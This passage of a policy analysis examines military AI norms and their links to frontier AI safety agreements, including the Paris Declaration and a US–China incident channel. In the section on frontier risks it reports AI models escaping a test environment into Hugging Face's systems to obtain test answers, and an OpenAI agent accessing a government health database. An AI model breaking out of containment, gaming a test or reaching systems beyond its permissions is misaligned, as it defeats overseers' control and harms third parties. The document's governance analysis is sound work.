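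Still, the dispute revealed that the maker of a leading model considered it too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, a fact that governments had not published. Under the Declaration, a government should learn this from its own tests. The company had a commercial reason to exaggerate its caution, but a much stronger one to keep the Pentagon as a customer. In public, the Pentagon argued about who had the right to decide, rather than presenting test results showing that Claude was reliable enough.

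### Allies that depend on American systems

European governments had assumed that the weapons they bought from the United States would comply with the shared principles, according to ICDS (2026), a brief published on 24 November by a defence research centre in Estonia. The brief says Washington has since "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's AI strategy. It calls for European allies to be able to use AI in war without the United States, which would require their own advanced models and the industry to support them.

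The brief somewhat overstates the break, since NSPM-11 still contains a lot of language about testing, but the worry about dependence is justified. A European army may test an American model and approve it for one use, and the supplier may then replace the model within weeks to meet the Pentagon's schedule. The army must then retest as quickly as the Americans do, accept the new version without testing it, or keep an old version that its allies no longer run. Its contract could include a right to delay updates, but a small customer has little power to insist on one.

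The memorandum gives allies a limited role. The State Department is to engage them on the threats that foreign AI poses, and the Pentagon's strategy refers to using their "access, capabilities, investments, and insights". Neither text proposes writing rules with them.

A European alternative would not be safer just because it was European. The ICDS paper calls for Europe to deploy military AI faster as well as safely, and describes adoption across the continent as uneven. A government that fears Russia and is behind schedule on its own model will be tempted to shorten the tests too.

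Britain has moved closer to Washington while backing the allied norms. On 22 September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States whose aims include closer military interoperability. A month earlier, he had signed an agreement that lets Britain train its systems on Ukrainian battlefield data. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. They call for mandatory testing and openness about how the armed forces use AI, and warn that without such measures rapid investment may undermine British security.

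The Ukrainian data could help with testing because they record how systems perform against jamming and camouflage, but they would be less helpful for a war at sea or in a desert. Cole and Wilkinson also describe fears in Westminster of a "kill switch", meaning that Washington could shut down systems on which British forces rely. The Pentagon expressed much the same fear about Anthropic. Unlike the United States, Britain cannot respond by blacklisting the supplier, because that supplier is also its closest ally.

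### Evidence from actual wars

The best evidence that a state keeps these norms would come from its legal reviews, test results and investigations of incidents. States have published some material on their legal reviews. In 2016 Britain described how its lawyers review new weapons, and in 2018 Australia submitted an account of its own process to the CCW. Both documents explain procedures, so they cannot show whether the lawyers ever rejected an AI system.

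Pentagon officials have revealed less about individual weapons. After the 2023 update to Directive 3000.09, they repeatedly declined to discuss which systems had gone through its review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). It is reasonable to keep details of a particular weapon secret, but the department could publish a yearly count of reviews, refusals and waivers that would tell an enemy almost nothing. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews stop bad weapons or whether nobody submits weapons for review.

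The hardest case is the war with Iran. The US military confirmed that it used advanced AI tools there and said that humans made the final decisions. Cole and Wilkinson recount reports that an algorithm identified a school as a target, apparently from outdated data, and that the people overseeing it missed the error before a US strike hit the school. A UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a potential war crime.

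If these reports are accurate, having a human involved did not prevent the failure that the Declaration was meant to make less likely. Its measures on auditing data sources and on automation bias apply directly to this case. An investigation could establish how old the data were, whether the analyst could see their date, and how long the analyst had to check. Publishing the findings would strengthen the norm's credibility more than another promise of human responsibility, even if they embarrassed the army that made the mistake.

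Other cases are weaker evidence of how endorsing states behave. Human rights organisations accuse Israel of using an AI-assisted targeting system called Lavender in a campaign that killed thousands of civilians, which Israel denies. Israel backed neither the Hague nor the Seoul text. In July 2026 a Russian drone reportedly killed three Ukrainian civilians without any human involvement, the first documented case of its kind in Ukraine. Russia has rejected the allied norms from the start.

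### The norms without their first sponsor

The norms have mostly failed to limit the United States. Washington stopped the Declaration's meetings, declined the A Coruña text and gave a board the power to waive US procedures, and the norms attached no serious consequences to any of this. These actions may not even have broken the Declaration, which calls for "appropriate" safeguards and so allows a government to decide that speed is the safer choice.

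American officials have not rejected the norms entirely, however. They still describe their policy as responsible, require testing, and deny that they want weapons without human involvement. They probably would not offer these assurances if they thought the norms were worthless. Congress, the courts and allied buyers can use the assurances to hold the government to account, though so far the argument has been more about who interprets the limits than about what they should be.

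In the other states, the norms survive mainly as national policy. The Netherlands attached conditions to its use of Palantir software, Germany maintains its ban on fully autonomous attacks, and British critics can judge their government by the texts it endorsed. The landmine treaty shows that a norm can last for decades without the United States, but its members accepted legal duties and reported on them. The states that still support the military AI texts have no treaty and currently no regular meeting to compare their conduct.

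The American change probably matters most to undecided rivals. In the original game of restraint, an army had reason to test only if it thought its rival was at least 2/3 likely to do the same. A Chinese planner who put that chance at 70% in 2024 might put it at 60% after reading that "speed wins" in an official American strategy, and would then stop waiting for test results. An army that tests because faulty weapons would hurt its own troops was never much influenced by Washington's example.

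## Do military AI norms carry over to frontier AI safety?

There is little evidence so far that the tests, officials and working habits behind military AI norms have helped governments cooperate on frontier AI. Such help could make the norms useful even if they do little to restrain armies. The main international texts on frontier AI from 2026 do not cite NATO's principles, the Political Declaration or REAIM. The clearest borrowing has been from frontier safety into military texts.

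The two fields also address different risks. Military norms mostly concern how armed forces use AI, while frontier safety concerns what a very capable model might help a criminal do, or might do itself if its makers lose control of it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models were after the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. The episode began in a company's own test, before any military use of the models.

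### What governments have agreed on frontier AI

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together. China and the United States both signed, about nine months after endorsing REAIM's Hague text, which was equally general.

Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test frontier models. A year later, ten members, including the EU but not China, launched a network of such institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the word "safety" had meanwhile become less popular. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,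 and the summits after Bletchley took names such as "Action" and "Impact".

The G7 summit at Évian, France, in June 2026 gave companies a bigger role but produced little on frontier safety. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral joined the leaders for a working lunch. Tanner and colleagues report that the AI discussions covered supply chains, incident sharing, infrastructure and children's online safety. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's scheme for developers to report on their safety work, although ministers had updated it in May.

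Governments returned to safety after the Hugging Face breach. On 21 September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. It also calls on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN members to explore an international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when models reach certain capabilities. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later.

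Eleven of the first 20 countries to sign belong to NATO. The others include Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, as well as Kenya and Kazakhstan, both founding members of China's AI organisation. Estonia and Latvia also signed, although neither had endorsed the A Coruña text on military AI seven months earlier. The United States backed neither text, so its absence alone does not explain why they did not endorse the military one. They may find it easier to support a text whose first demands are on companies rather than on their own armed forces.

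Two days after the launch, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a meeting on frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls it the Council's first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

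The Council could in principle make binding demands, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto them. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the meeting that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's representative wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. A binding resolution therefore looks unlikely, although the Council is one of the few UN bodies that can discuss military and civilian AI together.

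### The Paris Declaration beside the military texts

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the most detailed of the new texts, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

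Under the first of the three commitments, the signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework covers loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. NATO set out to write a similar certification standard for military AI but has never published one.

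Under the second commitment, on responsibility, developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and support independent evaluation "where appropriate". They also promise ways to shut down model operations within their control, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown clause goes beyond the Political Declaration, which centres on defined military uses and, in its final version, treats an off switch as one possible safeguard. It also revives an idea that lawmakers had dropped. CSIS found that a mandatory shutdown provision was among the most controversial parts of a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes one.

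A shutdown mechanism helps only if somebody notices the problem. OpenAI was able to deactivate and encrypt the unreleased model after the July breach, but Hugging Face had detected the intrusion first. The phrase "within their control" leaves another gap, because a company that has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) cannot switch off the copies that other people have downloaded.

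The third commitment is to share information and give early warning of serious incidents. Governments will offer confidential channels to whistleblowers, and all the signatories will consider aligning how they classify incidents. The A Coruña text also recommends ways for armed forces to report incidents. The Call for Control had asked UN members to explore an international institution, but the Paris signatories will explore only "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

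| Text | States | Companies | United States | China | Who has most to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | About 60 | None | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Defence ministries |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, February 2026 | 45 on Spain's later list | None | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Defence ministries |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 at launch, plus the European Commission | None | Did not sign at launch | Did not sign at launch | Companies, governments and UN members |
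| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 | 9 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Companies |

The two Paris lists match poorly. Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI have their headquarters in the United States, Black Forest Labs is German and Domyn is Italian, but none of those three countries signed. A company can evidently make promises to foreign governments that its own government has not joined. Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers are missing from the company list. The signatories of the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments did include a Chinese company, Zhipu.

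According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French AI safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is hard to enforce. The criticism is fair because the declaration, much like the military texts, sets no deadlines or penalties and names no body to check compliance. A company that breaks its promise may still face consequences if a customer, regulator or court later cites the promise against it.

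The six NATO members that signed in Paris had all endorsed the A Coruña text, and Bahrain had helped lead the Political Declaration's group on testing and assurance. This overlap probably exists because the same foreign ministries favor international rules on technology, not because a military coalition is moving into civilian AI. The Paris text lists its foundations, among them the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the Évian meeting, the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control. All of these concern civilian AI or AI in general, and the list includes no text on military AI.

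### Two votes on civilian AI

Countries that align on military AI norms did not vote together on civilian AI in 2026, which suggests that those norms have not formed lasting camps. On 12 February, the UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour with China and Russia (Associated Press, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because the panel includes a Russian expert.

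In November the allies sided with Washington again. Russia's draft on non-military AI passed in committee by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), though Russia's state news agency had reported 42. On the higher count, 104 of the 183 states that took part voted against the draft or abstained. The EU objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before the substantive talks had begun, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to attend the next UN dialogue on AI.

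The two votes are consistent if the allies want the UN to have a role in civilian AI but do not want Russia to define that role. That position differs from Washington's, and it gives little support to the fear that allied military texts would produce a bloc that votes together on all AI issues.

### Five possible channels

Shared testing methods are the most obvious way for military norms to help frontier safety, and defence officials have taken part in frontier testing. In November 2024 the American institute set up a taskforce that included the Defense Department to test models for national security risks. Three months later its British counterpart said it would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. In both cases defence experts were to help judge how much a model could help an attacker. But there seems to be no public case of a frontier tester adopting a method that governments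 developed to carry out NATO's principles or the Political Declaration.

The two kinds of test also have different aims. Under the military norms, an army defines a use and checks whether the system performs well in it, while a frontier evaluator searches for dangerous abilities that nobody intended the model to have. A model that summarises intelligence reports reliably enough for a headquarters might also be able to break out of a test environment, and tests of its summaries would not reveal this.

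Procurement affects the companies more directly, because armies and civilians buy from the same firms. A company that learned to meet the reliability requirements in the White House's June memorandum could improve its commercial models too, but no published case shows this happening. In the best-documented contract dispute, the Pentagon instead pressed Anthropic to remove limits on how the military could use Claude.

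A scheme for early access could still connect the two. Tanner and colleagues explain that a June 2026 executive order lets developers voluntarily give the federal government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. In the earlier example, an army that used one model for 50 tasks needed about twelve teams to test every use within the Pentagon's 30-day deployment target. If its testers could also use the 30 days before release, about six teams would be enough. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, helps lead the scheme. But the only purpose the order sets for early access is to identify which models the order covers, and it is unclear how the scheme relates to the civilian institute's tests.

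Incident reporting has a closer parallel. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed at their Washington summit in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The A Coruña text also recommends considering crisis channels, but neither country endorsed it, and both already had the Cold War hotlines as a precedent. There is no public evidence that either government took the idea from an allied text, or that an army's reports of AI failures have helped anyone understand a frontier model.

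The US–Chinese channel also lacks some basic details, including a shared name for its subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while Beijing announced one for "AI incidents". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not explain who will staff the channel or what follows an alert.

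CSIS found that American state bills define catastrophic risk using thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If the two governments adopted those thresholds for alerts, they would not have to report anything like the Hugging Face breach, which killed nobody and apparently cost far less. They would probably learn more from small incidents, because these happen more often and leave time to respond.

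The best-supported channel is the officials and experts who work on both military AI and frontier AI safety. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist long concerned with the control of advanced AI, sat on the REAIM commission with Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher who also works on AI safety. The Dutch government co-founded REAIM and signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration. Campaigners for international "red lines" on AI also address both subjects. Their examples include handing nuclear launch authority to AI, killing without meaningful human control, and releasing uncontrolled cyber agents, according to CoinGeek.

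Where such people may have carried ideas between the two fields, the ideas mostly began in frontier safety. The A Coruña text took up artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, which AI researchers had already debated for years. NATO's revised strategy commits the alliance to learning from AI safety bodies. Ideas that frontier developers first met in a military text are harder to name. Human responsibility, testing and incident reporting appear in both fields, but engineers, airlines and regulators used them long before 2021.

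The last channel is trust between governments, and the most promising case involves two rivals. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The reported agreement is much broader than the 2024 Biden–Xi promise on nuclear weapons, but it could demand little, since a person who only switches on a drone is arguably "involved" in every attack it makes.

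The same round of meetings dealt with frontier AI. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The nuclear agreement may have made that conversation easier. But both leaders also wanted to preserve a trade truce, and the July breach had given them a new reason to discuss AI accidents. Either could explain the frontier dialogue without any influence from military norms.

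Objections to international rules carry over from military AI to frontier AI much more visibly than trust does. In a 2025 discussion of military AI, American officials told the UN that they would reject its efforts to control AI. They repeated the argument in February about the scientific panel and in September at the Security Council. Russia objected to companies' role in the 2025 resolution on military AI, and a year later its representative told the Council that dialogue on frontier AI should be between governments.

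### What gets in the way

Defence exclusions separate military and civilian officials who might learn from one another. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on AI, excludes national defence. The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue are also limited to non-military AI. If an army discovers that a language model gives confident answers from outdated data, none of these arrangements provides a mandate to ask about it.

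The EU AI Act's military exclusion covers only AI used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells a general-purpose model to European hospitals must therefore meet the Act's requirements for that model even if it also sells it to an army. Civilian rules can thus improve the AI that soldiers use, but there is no equivalent way for lessons from military use to reach the civilian regulator.

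A second obstacle is that companies, not governments, build frontier models. A defence minister who endorses the Political Declaration can order the army to follow it, but the same government may have no authority over a laboratory in California and may not be an important customer either. Developers' own practice has so far shaped the rules for frontier AI, and military texts have had no visible part in them. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found four requirements in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The American bills that became law were modest and resembled what the companies already did.

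Timing makes the problem worse, because a model may be dangerous while its developer is still training it or using it internally, before anybody has chosen a military use to test it for. One concern is that AI systems will do more and more of the work of designing their successors, faster than people can check it. The military texts could help with parts of this, such as keeping audit trails, but their rules on who is responsible for an attack don't help decide whether a company should pause a training run.

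Secrecy limits shared evaluation of both military and frontier AI. Armies hide weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, and companies protect trade secrets and model weights. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous instructions. Suppose two national institutes each have an independent 60% chance of catching a particular flaw. If they share results, each government has an 84% chance of learning about it. If both classify their findings, that chance is only 60%. Requiring institutes to at least tell each other that a serious flaw exists would recover part of the difference without revealing the method, provided the developer then investigated.

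### Access to models as a reward

Earlier arms and technology rules spread to rivals most readily when their sponsors could offer a benefit. For frontier AI, the obvious benefit is access to the best models. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed a version of this in 2024, called "Chips for Peace". Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and coordinate export controls so that outsiders could not undercut them. He modeled the proposal on the nuclear bargain, in which states that give up the bomb can receive help with civilian reactors.

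Access has become valuable enough to make this plausible. CSIS cites reports that Anthropic's Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. A government with early access to such a model could fix its own systems before attackers found the same flaws.

The reward would work only if members could rely on it. On 12 June 2026 a US export control directive blocked people who were not American citizens from using Mythos and a related model, Fable. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended both models for several weeks. The directive applied equally to Norwegian and Chinese officials, so a government that had accepted strict safety rules in return for access would have lost it along with governments that had accepted none.

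The reward's value also depends on how far ahead the members' models are. Suppose outsiders can get an equally good model nine months later, and the club's safety tests delay each release by three months. Members still gain six months. If the gap shrinks to three months, they gain nothing and have an incentive to leave. China is even harder to attract, since it builds capable models of its own and has reason not to depend on American ones. Access is more likely to appeal to countries without a leading developer.

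The main objection is that withholding models would deepen the division the rules are meant to reduce. Excluded countries could turn to Chinese suppliers or to WAICO, and they would have evidence for the complaint that a few countries monopolise AI. In the November debate, Cuba said that developing countries needed a real part in creating the technology and setting its rules. Many governments friendlier to Washington would agree.

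Some exclusion would harm the members too. A hospital in a country outside the club may run the same software as one inside it, and an attacker who takes over the first can use it to attack the second. The club would do better to share security fixes and help with testing widely, and to reserve only early or unrestricted access for members. In a similar spirit, the Call for Control asks that countries in every region have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation".

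### Who should go first

An allies-first design for frontier AI would extend the institutes' network and the Hiroshima process, then invite others. Its members already know how to compare tests, and several have written military AI rules together. But the United States hosts most of the leading developers and no longer wants the same kind of agreement as its allies. An American diplomat told the General Assembly in February that Washington would support "like-minded nations" working together on AI. In June it joined 34 other countries in signing a statement that promotes growth. Allies can still agree on safety tests without Washington, but they then have to persuade American companies one at a time.

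China might also set up a rival evaluation system. In July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for testing models. The division would do little harm if the allies' institutes and the Chinese initiative published comparable results. But if each recognised only its own tests, a developer that wanted to sell everywhere would have to pass both sets.

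Starting with the United States and China would involve the two governments with the most influence over frontier development. A warning channel could be useful to both even if neither accepted limits on what it builds, and it may be all they will agree to for now. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported from Shenzhen that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control.

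A channel between Washington and Beijing would also exclude other countries affected by AI incidents. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Without access to the channel, Australia would have to learn of the next such incident from the company, Washington or its own engineers.

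The third design, middle powers working with companies, has produced the most specific promises. It can reach a developer during training, which no military text does, and it does not need either great power's signature. Many people inside the companies want outside help. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories' concern resembles the game of restraint described earlier, since a company that slows down alone may only help a less careful competitor.

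They addressed Washington because middle powers cannot solve that problem for them. Norway and the Netherlands could help write a test, but they cannot require Google or xAI to take it, or check whether a Chinese developer has paused. Washington can also override what American companies promise abroad. Under an export order like June's, Anthropic might be unable to let a Finnish evaluator examine its newest model, whatever it had signed in Paris.

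These designs would work better together. Middle powers and companies could develop a common format for test results and incident reports, and the United States and China could use parts of it in their own channel without joining the Paris Declaration. The allied institutes could do much of the technical work. Military norms would add some experienced officials and a few procedures, particularly for reporting incidents and keeping records, but the frontier texts already include most of these procedures from other sources.

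The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the coalitions and the US–Chinese deal might eventually come together in UN processes. The UN held a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, and Finland's minister there said it had heeded the Call for Control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The UN's global dialogue on AI will next meet in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet provided for any session after that.
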